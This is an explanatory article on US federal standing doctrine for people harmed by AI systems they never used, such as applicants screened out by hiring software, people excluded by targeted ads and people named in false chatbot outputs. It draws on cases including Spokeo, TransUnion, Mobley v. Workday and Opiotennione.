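# Standing to sue over AI systems one never used: personal injury and generalized grievances in US federal courts

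## What a plaintiff must show before a federal court will hear the case

Standing is the requirement that a plaintiff, the person who brings a lawsuit, have a personal stake in the dispute before a court may decide it. In US federal courts, this requirement comes from Article III of the Constitution, which limits those courts to "cases" and "controversies". When a plaintiff lacks standing, the judge dismisses the suit without deciding whether the defendant broke the law. State courts have their own rules, some of them looser.

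The requirement matters in disputes over artificial intelligence because many of the people an AI system affects never chose to use it. An employer may buy software that ranks job applicants, who never see it. A chatbot may falsely accuse a man when someone else asks about him by name. These people are affected non-users, meaning they were harmed by a system that someone else chose and ran. Some of them can sue in federal court and others can't, often depending on whether the harm is real and their own.

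Three years before he joined the Supreme Court, Antonin Scalia summarized standing as a question for the plaintiff, "What's it to you?" The justices still use it, most recently in *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections* (2026), a case about mail-in ballots. They usually justify the standing requirement by the separation of powers. In *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), Justice Brett Kavanaugh pointed to 1793, when the Court told President George Washington that it did not give legal advice. On this view, courts settle disputes between parties who have something to lose, and a citizen who merely thinks the government is acting illegally should take that complaint to Congress, the President or the voters.

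Critics doubt that much of this is in the Constitution. *The Evolution of Standing and the Need for Foundational Realism*, a 2025 note in the *Washington University Law Review*, points out that Article III contains neither the word "standing" nor the phrase "injury in fact", and argues that the justices have bent the doctrine toward plaintiffs they favor. *The Court Continues to Confuse Standing* (Pushaw, 2024) finds that close attention from the Court has not made the doctrine more coherent, but grants that every justice accepts the need for a personal stake. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a case about false terrorist alerts on credit reports, the Supreme Court majority addressed the history by saying that Congress rarely let uninjured people sue until the twentieth century, so the Court had little occasion to insist on an injury. Whichever side is right, a plaintiff who files today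 has to meet the modern test.

### The three elements

The test for standing took its standard form in the Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), where conservation groups lost because they could not show that a federal rule about projects abroad would harm any of their members. The plaintiff must show an injury in fact, meaning a harm that is concrete, particularized, and either actual or imminent. The injury must be fairly traceable to the defendant's conduct (traceability, or causation), and a judgment for the plaintiff must be likely to remedy it (redressability).

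Suppose a courier backs a van into a woman's garden fence. The broken fence is her injury. The courier's driving caused it, not last week's storm, and damages would pay for a new one. Those three facts are enough. Most ordinary lawsuits pass the test this easily, so nobody involved in them mentions standing.

In 2024, Kavanaugh listed physical harm, lost money, damaged property and violated constitutional rights as common examples of injury. He also observed that causation and redressability usually go together, because stopping the defendant's harmful conduct or paying for the damage will typically remedy the injury. Most disputes over standing are therefore about injury and causation. But a plaintiff can still show causation without redressability. If the woman with the fence asked only for an order that the courier company publish its accident figures, the order would not get her fence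 repaired or paid for.

### Concrete and particularized

Injury in fact includes two requirements that are easy to confuse. The injury must be concrete, meaning real and not abstract, and particularized, meaning that it affects the plaintiff in a personal and individual way.

A man who lives three streets away from the fence the courier damaged has no standing to sue over it. The damage is real, so it is concrete, but it did not happen to him. If the same courier had once brought him a parcel with his surname misspelled on the label, that mistake would be particularized because it concerned him individually. He would still have no standing to sue over it, because the parcel arrived and he lost nothing, so the injury was not concrete.

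The leading case on the difference is the Supreme Court's *Spokeo, Inc. v. Robins* (2016). Spokeo ran a "people search engine" that assembled a profile from a wide range of databases when a visitor typed in a name. Someone (the complaint did not specify who) searched for Thomas Robins, who later learned that his profile described him as married with children, in his fifties, employed, fairly affluent and the holder of a graduate degree. Robins alleged that all of this was wrong. He sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 statute that requires companies that compile consumer reports to follow reasonable procedures to keep them accurate. An individual can collect statutory damages of $100 to $1,000 for each willful violation without proving any loss.

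The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let Robins's suit proceed because Spokeo had allegedly violated his own rights, not just other people's, and because his interest in the handling of his credit information was individual, not collective. The Supreme Court sent the case back by six votes to two. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that both points concerned particularization and that the lower court had not addressed concreteness. He gave a wrong zip code as an example of an error that is about a particular person but does no harm, since it is hard to see how publishing one, with nothing more, could hurt anybody.

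An injury can be concrete without being tangible. Libel law, for example, has long let people recover for damage to their reputation that is hard to measure. For intangible harms, Alito told judges to consider Congress's judgment and whether the harm closely resembles one that English or American courts have traditionally remedied. Congress can let people sue over a real harm that the law used to ignore, but a real harm is still required. A plaintiff who alleges only a "bare procedural violation", with no harm or serious risk of harm attached, therefore has no standing.

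The majority did not decide whether Robins's own injury was concrete. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, in dissent, thought it plainly was, because Robins said he was unemployed and looking for work, and the profile made him look overqualified, expensive to hire and tied down by a family. In 2017, after the case went back, the Ninth Circuit again found standing, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it again, according to the Wikipedia article *Spokeo, Inc. v. Robins*.

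Justice Clarence Thomas joined the majority but reasoned differently. He thought that if Congress had created a duty owed to Robins personally, such as a duty to get his information right, a breach would be injury enough. Robins would have to show further harm only for duties owed to the public at large, such as the duty to post a toll-free number. A version of this view came within one vote of prevailing in *TransUnion*, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, still argues for something close to it in *Article III Standing*. The group argues that a suit between two private parties doesn't intrude on the executive branch, which was the original worry behind the doctrine. Kavanaugh, writing for the *TransUnion* majority, objected that requiring only a particularized injury would restrain Congress very little, because Congress could declare that everyone has an individual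 right to clean air, and then anyone could sue any polluter in the country.

### What the plaintiff has to prove, and when

A plaintiff must show standing for each claim she makes and each form of relief she wants. If a courier's van damaged her fence, she can ask for the price of the fence. That damage alone does not give her standing to seek an injunction, a court order that would keep the courier out of her lane. For that, she must also show that the van is likely enough to hit something of hers again.

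Suing as a group doesn't relax the rule much. The people who bring a class action must have been injured themselves, and every class member needs standing to recover individual damages. But when several plaintiffs join in one suit, as the candidates did in *Bost*, the case can proceed if at least one of them has standing.

The plaintiff has the burden of establishing standing throughout the case, and under *Lujan* that burden gets heavier at each stage. If the defendant moves to dismiss at the start, the judge takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and decides whether they plausibly show an injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Fairly general allegations may be enough. Robins's complaint did not say how he came to see his profile, and the justices did not count that omission against him.

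A suit that survives usually moves on to discovery, in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. Afterward the defendant can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The plaintiff can no longer rely on allegations at that point and must produce specific facts, in sworn statements or other evidence, though the judge still assumes that those facts are true. At trial the defendant can dispute them, and the plaintiff must prove them. The woman can therefore start by alleging that the van broke her fence. By summary judgment she needs evidence such as a photograph or a statement from a neighbor who saw it happen, and at trial the neighbor may face cross-examination. This sequence helps a plaintiff whose best evidence is in the defendant's files, if her complaint reaches discovery.

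### Standing, a legal claim, and winning

It is possible to have standing and no case. A shopkeeper who loses half her customers to a cheaper rival has lost real money, the rival caused the loss, and a payment would make it good. No law forbids lower prices, so she will lose anyway. (The *Lujan* formula describes an injury as the invasion of a "legally protected interest", which muddies this a little, because it can sound like a demand for a winning claim. Kavanaugh's list of the elements in 2024 does without those words.)

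A person can also have a statutory right to sue and still lack standing because, as Kavanaugh wrote in *TransUnion*, "an injury in law is not an injury in fact." The standard illustration comes from the same opinion. A factory in Maine pollutes a neighbor's land in breach of a federal environmental statute, and both the neighbor and somebody in Hawaii sue. Even if Congress has given both of them the right to sue and collect statutory damages, only the neighbor may proceed in federal court, because the pollution did not harm the plaintiff in Hawaii.

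A plaintiff with standing and a recognized claim may still lose. Michael Bost, a congressman from Illinois, challenged the state's practice of counting mail-in ballots that arrive up to two weeks after election day. He had won his previous race with 75% of the vote, and the appeals court saw no real threat to him. The Supreme Court let him sue. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a candidate's interest in a lawful count differs in kind from a voter's. He compared Bost to a runner in a 100-meter race that the organizers lengthen to 105 meters, which harms every runner regardless of who would have won. The Court did not decide whether Illinois may count the late ballots.

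As of January 2026, the nine justices had also split three ways over what injury, if any, was Bost's own. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, would have relied on the money his campaign had to spend, and she objected to a special rule for candidates, according to the Constitutional Law Reporter (2026). Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, reasoning that everyone who lives under a law suffers in much the same way when officials depart from it.

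### People who never dealt with the defendant

None of the three elements depends on whether the plaintiff ever dealt with the defendant. A pedestrian hit by a car can sue the driver even if the two had never met. The landowner in Maine need not have bought anything from the factory. The majority in *Spokeo* did not discuss whether Robins had been a customer.

A plaintiff who never used a product may still find it harder to show an injury. The plaintiffs in the 2024 case were doctors and medical associations who opposed abortion and neither prescribed nor took mifepristone, an abortion drug. They sued the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for relaxing its rules on the drug. The Supreme Court unanimously held that they had no standing, though it did not limit standing to users. Kavanaugh listed outsiders who can often show an injury when the government regulates someone else, including competitors,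 suppliers, owners of adjacent property and visitors to national forests. But the plaintiffs could not suffer side effects from a drug they didn't take, and the doctors' other theories of harm depended on too many uncertain steps, so all that remained was their objection to what other people were doing.

Since *Lujan*, the Court has said that standing is "substantially more difficult" to establish when the plaintiff challenges the government's treatment of someone else, because the injury depends on how that third party reacts. That statement concerns suits against the government. When a woman sues the company whose software injured her, the chain of causation includes no regulator, although it may well include an employer, a landlord or a bank.

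### Four situations

Affected non-users come to court in four situations, and different parts of the test give trouble in each.

An AI system can injure people by screening them out. Software may rank an applicant's résumé too low for any human to read it, or a landlord may turn a family away because of a score. Losing a job or an apartment this way is a very concrete injury, and it is clearly personal to the applicant. Tracing the injury to the software is harder, because the applicant seldom knows what the software did, and the employer made the final decision.

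When a chatbot invents a criminal record for a named man, or an image generator produces a nude picture of a real woman, the output is clearly about that person. Whether it has done them concrete harm can depend on who saw it. In *TransUnion*, the Court let people sue over false terrorist alerts that the company had sent to businesses, but not over alerts it had kept in its own files.

Other people find that a system holds their data or their work. For example, a novelist's books were used in a training set, or a man's photograph is stored in a face-recognition database. They can point to something of their own in the system, but they may struggle to say what they have lost as a result, especially if the system has not reproduced or disclosed it.

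Some people face a risk that they share with many others, like the residents of a city where driverless cars operate, or anybody who fears that a chatbot will help a stranger build a weapon. The number of people affected doesn't by itself defeat standing. Alito noted in *Spokeo* that the victims of a mass tort, a wrong that injures many people, each suffer an injury of their own. But those victims have already been injured, while people who face only a risk must show that the harm is imminent enough to count and that it threatens them personally, beyond the concern any member of the public might feel.

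## People screened out or passed over by an algorithm

A job applicant who can prove that biased software cost her the job has an obvious injury. Very few rejected applicants can prove this, because the employer might have chosen one of two hundred other applicants after a fair review. If courts counted only the lost job as an injury, they would dismiss nearly every rejected applicant's case for lack of standing before hearing any evidence about the screening tool.

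In discrimination cases, the Supreme Court has avoided this result by treating unequal treatment as itself an injury. A plaintiff who had to compete under a discriminatory rule has suffered what is called an equal-footing injury, whether or not they would otherwise have won. This theory suits job applicants well, but it has helped much less when an algorithm never showed the plaintiff the opportunity.

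### An injury that does not depend on winning

Robert Mathews retired from the US Postal Service in November 1977 and applied for Social Security benefits as the husband of an insured worker. He qualified for $153.30 a month, but a new rule reduced that benefit by the amount of any government pension, and his postal pension of $573 a month left him with nothing from Social Security as a husband. Congress had exempted women who retired in the next five years, but it exempted men only if they depended on their wives for half of their support, which Mathews did not. The statute also provided that nobody would get the exemption if a court found it invalid. Mathews could therefore win his sex discrimination suit and still receive no husband's benefit.

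The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously in *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984) that he had standing anyway. Justice William Brennan wrote that Mathews was claiming a right to equal treatment, not a right to any particular sum, and that discrimination can do serious harm apart from money by marking people as inferior. The fallback did not make the injury impossible to redress, because a court can also end unequal treatment by taking the benefit away from the favored group. (Mathews went on to lose. The Court upheld the exemption because it protected people who had planned their retirement around the old rules.)

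Nine years later, the Court applied similar reasoning to bidding. Jacksonville, Florida, reserved a tenth of its spending on contracts for businesses owned by women or members of minority groups. A contractors' association sued. Most of its members did not qualify for the program. The appeals court found no standing because the association had not shown that any member would have won a contract without the program. The Supreme Court reversed in *Northeastern Florida Chapter of the Associated General Contractors of America v. City of Jacksonville* (1993). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the injury was the inability to compete on an equal footing. The contractors had to show only that they were able and ready to bid and that the city's policy kept them from doing so on equal terms.

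The Supreme Court enforced the "able and ready" requirement in *Carney v. Adams* (2020), where a Delaware lawyer challenged a state rule that reserved seats on some courts for members of the two main political parties. The justices repeated that he didn't have to show he would have become a judge, but he lost because he had not shown that he was ready to apply.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is an African American man over forty who has a disability. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that handle applications through Workday, a California software firm, and that all of them rejected him. The rejections often came immediately or in the middle of the night, so he inferred that they were automated. In February 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers. Applicants like Mobley enter their details on a Workday platform, but he is an affected non-user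 of its screening features because the employers bought them and decided whether to turn them on.

Mobley's first complaint failed in January 2024. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let him proceed on disparate impact, which requires showing a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group but not an intent to discriminate. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, she reasoned that his many rejections, some within an hour of applying, made it plausible that the software was turning him down for something other than his qualifications.

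Mobley then asked for permission to invite others to join his age claim. The federal Age Discrimination in Employment Act lets workers sue together in a "collective action" if they are similarly situated and each of them opts in. Lin agreed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (May 16, 2025). By then, four other people over forty had joined Mobley, and each swore that they had submitted hundreds of applications and received almost as many rejections.

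The two sides argued mainly about two tools. Candidate Skills Match extracts and compares the skills listed in a job posting and an application, then gives the employer a rating such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday Assessment Connector allegedly uses machine learning to detect that an employer disfavors candidates from a protected group and then recommends fewer of them. Workday's lawyers told Lin that the connector is only a bridge to other companies' AI features, but they offered no evidence. In July 2025, Lin also included applicants whom employers had scored or ranked with HiredScore, a product that Workday had acquired later.

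Workday argued that applicants to different employers, with different qualifications and different rates of rejection, had too little in common. Lin thought they were alike in the relevant respect, because Workday's recommendations had allegedly made all of them "compete on unequal footing". She reasoned that the question of whether the system has a disparate impact on people over forty has the same answer for all of them, even if some employers relied on the system more than others.

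Workday also objected to the size of the group. It told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software since September 2020, so a notice might reach "hundreds of millions" of potential plaintiffs. Lin replied that the estimate ignored the limits she had put on the group. An applicant belongs to it only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was something less than a recommendation, and the result either went to the employer or produced an automatic rejection. If the group was enormous, she wrote, that was because Mobley had plausibly accused Workday of discriminating against an enormous number of people. *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal* (2026), a Mealey's legal news item, reported that the number of plaintiffs was in the thousands by April 2026.

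In the 2025 order, Lin ruled on collective certification, not standing. Workday had told her that it was not challenging the members' standing at that stage. The order's only direct effect was that people would receive a notice inviting them to join the collective. Lin did not find that the software discriminates against anyone, and Workday could ask her to break up the group once it had more evidence.

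Lin discussed standing anyway, to remove any doubt about how she had defined the group. An applicant who wants an injunction against the software needs to show that the tool denied him an equal footing and that he intends to apply for more jobs through Workday. He doesn't have to show that he was qualified, or even that the employer rejected him. But Lin acknowledged that qualifications could affect a person's standing to seek damages, and cited a plaintiff who had lost a damages claim against Arizona's transportation department because he had never bid for its work or shown that he could have competed for it.

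This generous view of who is injured comes from one trial judge, on a point the parties weren't contesting, so other courts are free to disagree.

### An example with numbers

Suppose 1,400 people apply for billing clerk jobs at a hospital, and the hospital uses software to recommend some of them for interviews.

| Age of applicants | Applied | Recommended | Selection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
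| Under 40 | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| 40 and over | 400 | 60 | 15% |

At the younger group's rate, 120 of the older applicants would have received a recommendation. Only 60 did, so the lower rate seems to have cost 60 older people an interview. But the software passed over 340 older people, and these totals don't show which 60 of them would otherwise have got through. If you pick one of the 340 at random, the chance that an equal rate would have helped is 60 in 340, or about 18%. (This assumes that the 60 who did get through would have got through anyway.)

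At trial, a plaintiff normally has to show that a fact is more likely than not. If the injury were the lost interview, all 340 would fail on these figures alone, although the software clearly kept some of them from getting an interview. If the injury is the loss of equal footing, they don't need to identify the 60. They still need evidence that the software caused the gap in rates, since a difference in the applicants could also explain it.

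Anita and Walter are two of the 340. Anita is 52 and has done the same job at another hospital for years. Walter is 58 and lacks a certificate that this hospital requires, so it would have rejected him whatever the software did. Both went through the same lopsided process. By Lin's reasoning, both can ask a court to stop it, provided they intend to apply for other jobs that use the software. Anita may also be able to show that she lost wages. Walter probably can't seek damages over this job, because he couldn't have gotten it anyway.

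The result changes if the software only enforced the hospital's own certificate rule and did not otherwise score Walter. Lin compared such software to a spreadsheet and would exclude from the collective anyone filtered out that way.

An appeals court might also hesitate over Walter because disparate impact is a fact about averages. The contractors in Jacksonville faced a written rule that put every firm outside the favored group at a disadvantage. If the hospital's software marks people down for long gaps in employment, which older applicants have more often, and Walter has never had one, then the tool is hard on people his age but hasn't been hard on him. It's difficult to say what was unequal about his footing. Lin did not have to address this argument. Workday distinguished the earlier cases on the ground that they concerned race or sex, not age, and she saw no principled reason for that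 difference to matter.

### What the court has decided since

In December 2025, Lin approved a plan for notifying potential members. Workday then argued that the age discrimination statute doesn't let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. Lin rejected that argument in March 2026, according to the trade publication HR Dive. The federal appeals courts based in Atlanta and Chicago had accepted it in 2016 and 2019, so an applicant in the states those courts cover can have the same injury as Mobley's group but no claim under that part of the statute.

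Lin's next major ruling, on June 22, 2026, also concerned the claims rather than standing. The plaintiffs had added claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, and Workday objected that many of them lived and had applied for jobs outside California. Lin let the claims proceed because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designed, maintained and ran its tools from its California headquarters. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, a law firm post by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, sets out her other reasons. Lin held that under California law, a company that screens applicants on an employer's behalf is liable for its own conduct, so the plaintiffs need not first show that each employer broke the law. This helps affected non-users, who may not know which employers relied on the score.

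Lin also allowed a disability claim by Jill Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer. Hughes alleges that hiring tools can infer illness from signs such as medical leave and mark people down for it. Another plaintiff, FaithLinh Rowe, lost a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because she had added it without the court's permission. For the same reason, Lin struck a theory that Workday was liable as an employer for using the disputed procedures to hire its own staff.

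Workday told HR Dive that the claims are false, that its customers keep full control over hiring, and that its tools consider job qualifications, not protected traits. It asked for an immediate appeal on the age claim. Lin refused because an appeal would not end the case any sooner, Mealey's reported that July in *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). Discovery was ongoing, so the plaintiffs had yet to prove that the software disadvantaged anyone.

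### An apartment hunter who saw no advertisements

Mobley knew about the jobs he didn't get, because he had applied for them. Online advertising can exclude people at an earlier stage. An advertiser on Facebook could choose an audience by age, location, interests and other traits. Facebook then used machine learning to select who within that audience would see the advertisement, since the advertiser had paid for only a limited number of views or clicks. People outside the audience didn't see the advertisement and had no way of noticing that they had missed it.

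Neuhtah Opiotennione was 55 and lived in Washington, D.C. In 2018 and early 2019, she was looking for an apartment to rent. Several property management companies were advertising apartments in the area on Facebook and had aimed the ads at people aged 50 or younger. None of these ads appeared in her News Feed, the stream of posts and ads that Facebook selects for each user. She found nothing suitable and bought a home in 2019.

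When she learned how the companies had targeted their advertisements, she sued them under local laws in Washington and neighboring Montgomery County, Maryland. (The federal Fair Housing Act does not cover age.) She said she would have clicked on the advertisements and applied for at least some of the apartments. Like Mobley, she had used the platform but not the tool she was complaining about, which the landlords had used.

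In *Neuhtah Opiotennione v. Bozzuto Management Company*, Judge Allison Rushing (2025) ruled against Opiotennione on behalf of a unanimous panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia and nearby states. The panel accepted at this early stage that the companies had aimed their advertisements at younger people, but it found no injury to Opiotennione herself.

She mainly argued a version of the equal-footing injury. She couldn't prove that she would have received any given advertisement, so she claimed to have lost "the same chance of receiving the ads as younger people". She said the discriminatory age limit was itself the injury and she needed to show nothing more. Rushing disagreed, reasoning that millions of Facebook users, including many in the younger group, never saw these advertisements. If the age limit was itself an injury, everyone outside the targeted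 audience could sue.

She compared Opiotennione with the earlier plaintiffs. Mathews received smaller benefits than a woman in his position would have, and Jacksonville barred the contractors from competing for certain contracts. Those plaintiffs had all faced discrimination in their own dealings, but nobody had barred Opiotennione from renting an apartment. By her own account, the companies would have approved her if she had applied.

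Rushing considered Opiotennione's search too passive to support standing. Opiotennione had not asked the companies for anything, and she had not described looking for their apartments on Google, on a rental site or with Facebook's own search function. Rushing wrote that her search, with respect to these companies, had consisted of scrolling through her News Feed and waiting for their advertisements to appear.

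One objection is that Opiotennione was looking for an apartment in the right city, at the right time, and on the platform where the companies were advertising. A 55-year-old homeowner in Ohio who wasn't looking to move was also outside the audience, but had much less to complain about. The contractors in Jacksonville only had to be ready to bid, and she said she was ready to apply. But the age limit kept little from her, which may better explain the result. A contractor who couldn't bid on a reserved contract had no other way to get it, whereas Opiotennione could have found and rented any of the apartments another way.

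### Vargas v. Facebook

Two years earlier, the Ninth Circuit had let a similar case proceed in *Vargas v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023). The plaintiffs sued Facebook itself, alleging that its tools let landlords exclude women of color, single parents, disabled people and others from seeing housing ads.

Rosemarie Vargas was a disabled Hispanic single mother who lived in New York City with two children. From August 2018 to April 2019 she was looking for a new home and searched Facebook Marketplace, the site's classified advertising section. Her searches for homes in Manhattan found none there. In early 2019 she sat down next to a white friend, and both entered the same search criteria. Facebook showed the friend more advertisements, in places Vargas would have preferred, and did not show them to Vargas.

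Two of the three judges held that Vargas had suffered a concrete and particularized injury by losing truthful information and a chance at housing. The lower court had faulted her for not identifying the advertisements she missed. The majority thought this made little sense because her claim was that Facebook had concealed them. Judge John Owens dissented because he thought the complaint did not plausibly show that an advertiser had used Facebook's tools to exclude her.

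The Ninth Circuit did not publish *Vargas* as a precedent, so later panels don't have to follow it. No judge asked for a vote on whether the full court should rehear the case. The caption lists Opiotennione among the original plaintiffs, though she did not join the appeal.

Rushing called *Vargas* "materially" different, not wrong, and pointed to the side-by-side search. By searching, Vargas made a request, and she received a worse answer than she should have. Her friend's screen was evidence that the answer was worse, and it gave some reason to connect the difference with who Vargas was. Opiotennione had made no request and had no comparison to offer.

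The choice of defendant also mattered, although Rushing did not discuss it at length. Vargas searched on Facebook and sued Facebook over the results, while Opiotennione sued landlords she had never been in contact with. A matched search on Marketplace would have strengthened Opiotennione's case, but she would still have needed to connect the missing results to those particular companies.

The injury in *Vargas* is receiving worse search results, which Vargas discovered through her friend. Someone who searches alone and receives the same thin results has the same injury, so it would be a mistake to treat the friend as a requirement. But the person searching alone doesn't know she has been injured, and would struggle to draft a complaint that survives a motion to dismiss.

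### Lost information and stigma

Opiotennione had two fallback arguments. One was that she had lost information about available apartments, and with it the chance to rent one.

Rushing answered, in part, that this was speculative. Besides setting an age limit, the companies had aimed some of the advertisements at people interested in pets, luxury goods or the property website Zillow, or at people who had recently been near the business. Facebook's algorithm then decided who within the chosen audience saw which advertisements. So even without the age limit, Opiotennione might have seen none of the advertisements. A rejected applicant like Mobley doesn't face this difficulty in the same form, because the software definitely processed his application.

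Rushing also found that Opiotennione had not really lost any information. The advertisements contained a picture, a short description and a link to the building's website, where anyone could see the rental details. Opiotennione did not claim that the companies had published anything only in the advertisements, or explain how having to find the website without the link harmed her.

Her other fallback argument was stigma, the insult of being treated as less welcome because of her age. *Heckler* had recognized that kind of harm, but four months later the Supreme Court limited it in a case about private schools.

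The plaintiffs in *Allen v. Wright* were parents of Black children in public schools undergoing desegregation. They said that the Internal Revenue Service was giving tax exemptions to private schools that discriminated by race, and they sued on behalf of a class they estimated at several million people. Their own children had never applied to the private schools. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor (1984) accepted that stigma is one of the most serious consequences of discrimination by the government, but she wrote that it gives standing only to people whom the government has "personally denied equal treatment". Otherwise, she reasoned, a Black person in Hawaii could challenge a tax exemption for a school in Maine.

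The parents also argued that the exemptions made it harder for their children to attend integrated schools. O'Connor agreed that this was a real injury but thought its link to the IRS was too weak. Brennan, who had written *Heckler*, dissented on the link because he thought withdrawing the exemptions would plainly help to integrate the public schools.

Some scholars think the limit on stigma should be reexamined. *Stigmatic Harm and Standing*, a law journal article from about two decades after *Allen*, observes that the Court has since relied on stigma, explicitly or implicitly, in cases about election districts and religion. Lower courts still apply the limit, as Rushing did here. She held that because the companies had not personally denied Opiotennione anything, any stigma was the abstract kind shared by every person over 50.

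Targeted advertising makes the stigma argument especially hard. In an older case that Rushing cited, Black plaintiffs had standing because they had personally read housing advertisements that would suggest a racial preference to an ordinary reader. The advertisements in Opiotennione's case did not mention age, and she never saw them in her feed. Facebook lets people click on an advertisement to find out why they are seeing it, but the explanation is attached to the advertisement, so the people best placed to discover an age limit are those who meet it.

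### How can someone ask for what she doesn't know about?

Rushing expected Opiotennione to have made some request. The obvious objection is that targeting is meant to keep people outside the audience from seeing an offer, and they can't ask for an offer they don't know about. On this view, the better a company conceals its discrimination, the safer it is from a lawsuit. The majority in *Vargas* had some sympathy for a similar point when it refused to make Vargas name advertisements she had never been shown.

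Rushing answered that the information was available elsewhere. Opiotennione could have found the companies' websites by searching for apartments in Washington, even if she knew nothing about the advertisements or the companies. This is a good answer for large apartment buildings with public websites, because anyone seriously looking for a home is likely to make such a search.

The answer that people could have found the information by searching is weaker if the offer exists only in the advertisement. Suppose a landlord sends people under 50 a link that takes $1,000 off the first month's rent, and doesn't mention the discount on its website. A 55-year-old who finds the website and rents an apartment at full price has lost a discount she couldn't have found by searching. Rushing's reasoning doesn't rule out standing for that plaintiff, because Rushing relied on the absence of any claim that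 the information was exclusive to the advertisements.

Even then, the other half of Rushing's reasoning would remain. The tenant would still have to make it plausible that she would have received the link if the landlord had not set an age limit, and Facebook's algorithm makes that difficult. Facebook and the landlord hold the records that could settle this, and she can't get them before discovery. The objection survives to that extent, because Rushing showed that Opiotennione could have found the apartments but not that she could have discovered the discrimination.

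### What would have changed the result

Opiotennione would probably have had standing if she had called one of the companies about apartments and an agent had falsely told her that there were none. The Supreme Court allowed a plaintiff to sue over a lie of that kind in *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982). A rejected application would probably also have been enough, if she could plausibly allege that she was rejected because of her age.

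A search like Vargas's might also have been enough, ideally alongside a 45-year-old with similar tastes who lived nearby and saw the companies' advertisements when Opiotennione did not. She would then have been personally denied the advertisements, and the pets and the luxury goods would have been a less likely explanation for why she didn't see them.

Opiotennione could have supported the lost-information argument by alleging that the companies offered an apartment or a discount only in the targeted advertisements, and by giving some reason to think she would otherwise have seen those advertisements. The stigma argument required her to have read an advertisement indicating that people her age weren't wanted.

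An ordinary web search would not have been enough to give Opiotennione standing, although Rushing faulted her for not describing one. If the search had led her to the companies' websites, she would have found the information she said she had lost. A search would help her case only if the results left something out because of her age.

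## False or intimate outputs about a person

Opiotennione struggled to show that the advertisers had done anything to her personally. A man whom a chatbot calls an embezzler doesn't have that problem, because the accusation names him. He still has to show that it did him real harm, which depends mostly on who read it.

The leading case is *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2021. Software that only compared names had put the same false label in thousands of people's files, and the Court had to decide which of those people the label had harmed.

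### The terrorist alerts

In 2002 TransUnion, one of the three big American credit reporting companies, began selling businesses an extra check against a list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals, with whom Americans generally may not do business. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the list. According to the majority opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, TransUnion's software compared only first and last names, not other details such as dates of birth, so it flagged thousands of law-abiding people.

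One of them was Sergio Ramirez, who went to a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, in February 2011 with his wife and father-in-law. After the couple settled on a price, the dealer ran a credit check. A salesman then told Ramirez that he was on a "terrorist list" and refused to sell him the car, so his wife bought it in her own name. Ramirez asked TransUnion for his credit file. TransUnion sent him a copy that left out the alert and told him about it in a separate letter. He consulted a lawyer and canceled a trip to Mexico.

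Ramirez sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act on behalf of the 8,185 people who had received a similar letter during a roughly seven-month period. A jury awarded each of them $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, more than $60 million in total. The Ninth Circuit cut this to about $40 million but held that the whole class had standing.

Both sides had agreed before the trial that TransUnion sent potential creditors reports on only 1,853 class members during those seven months. The other 6,332 had the same kind of alert in their files, but no potential creditor received it in that period. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the 1,853 could seek damages for the inaccurate alerts and the 6,332 could not. At the reduced award of about $4,900 a person, the 6,332 lost about $31 million in total.

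### Resemblance to a traditional harm

Justice Kavanaugh applied the test from *Spokeo*, which requires an intangible injury to have a "close relationship" to a harm that courts have traditionally remedied. His examples of such harms included damage to reputation, disclosure of private information, and intrusion upon seclusion (prying into a person's private affairs).

The 1,853 relied on defamation law, which covers false statements that damage a person's reputation. TransUnion objected that its alerts were not literally false, since they called each person only a "potential match". Kavanaugh replied that the historical counterpart need not be an "exact duplicate", and that being labeled a potential terrorist does much the same harm as being labeled a terrorist. By this reasoning, a chatbot's statement that a man "may have" a fraud conviction, rather than that he has one, would do little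 to help its developer contest standing.

The 6,332 could not use the same comparison because defamation requires publication to someone other than the statement's subject. Kavanaugh compared their files to an insulting letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer.

The plaintiffs argued that TransUnion's employees had seen the alerts, as had the outside firms that printed its letters. Kavanaugh answered that they had raised this argument too late and that it would have failed anyway, because many courts traditionally did not count disclosures inside a company as publication, and publication generally requires evidence that somebody read the document, not just processed it.

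They also pointed out that they were seeking damages for 46 months, while the agreement about who had received reports covered only seven. People usually request their credit file when they are about to borrow money, so creditors had probably received many of the 6,332 reports at some other time. Kavanaugh called this a serious argument. But the plaintiffs had the burden of proof at trial, and their lawyers could have contacted class members and asked. (The majority also held that the risk of a future disclosure, by itself, could not support a claim for damages.)

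### A property manager who didn't know what OFAC was

The parties in *TransUnion* did not argue about whether the businesses that received the 1,853 reports had read the alerts, but the Fourth Circuit had to decide that question in a case about an apartment.

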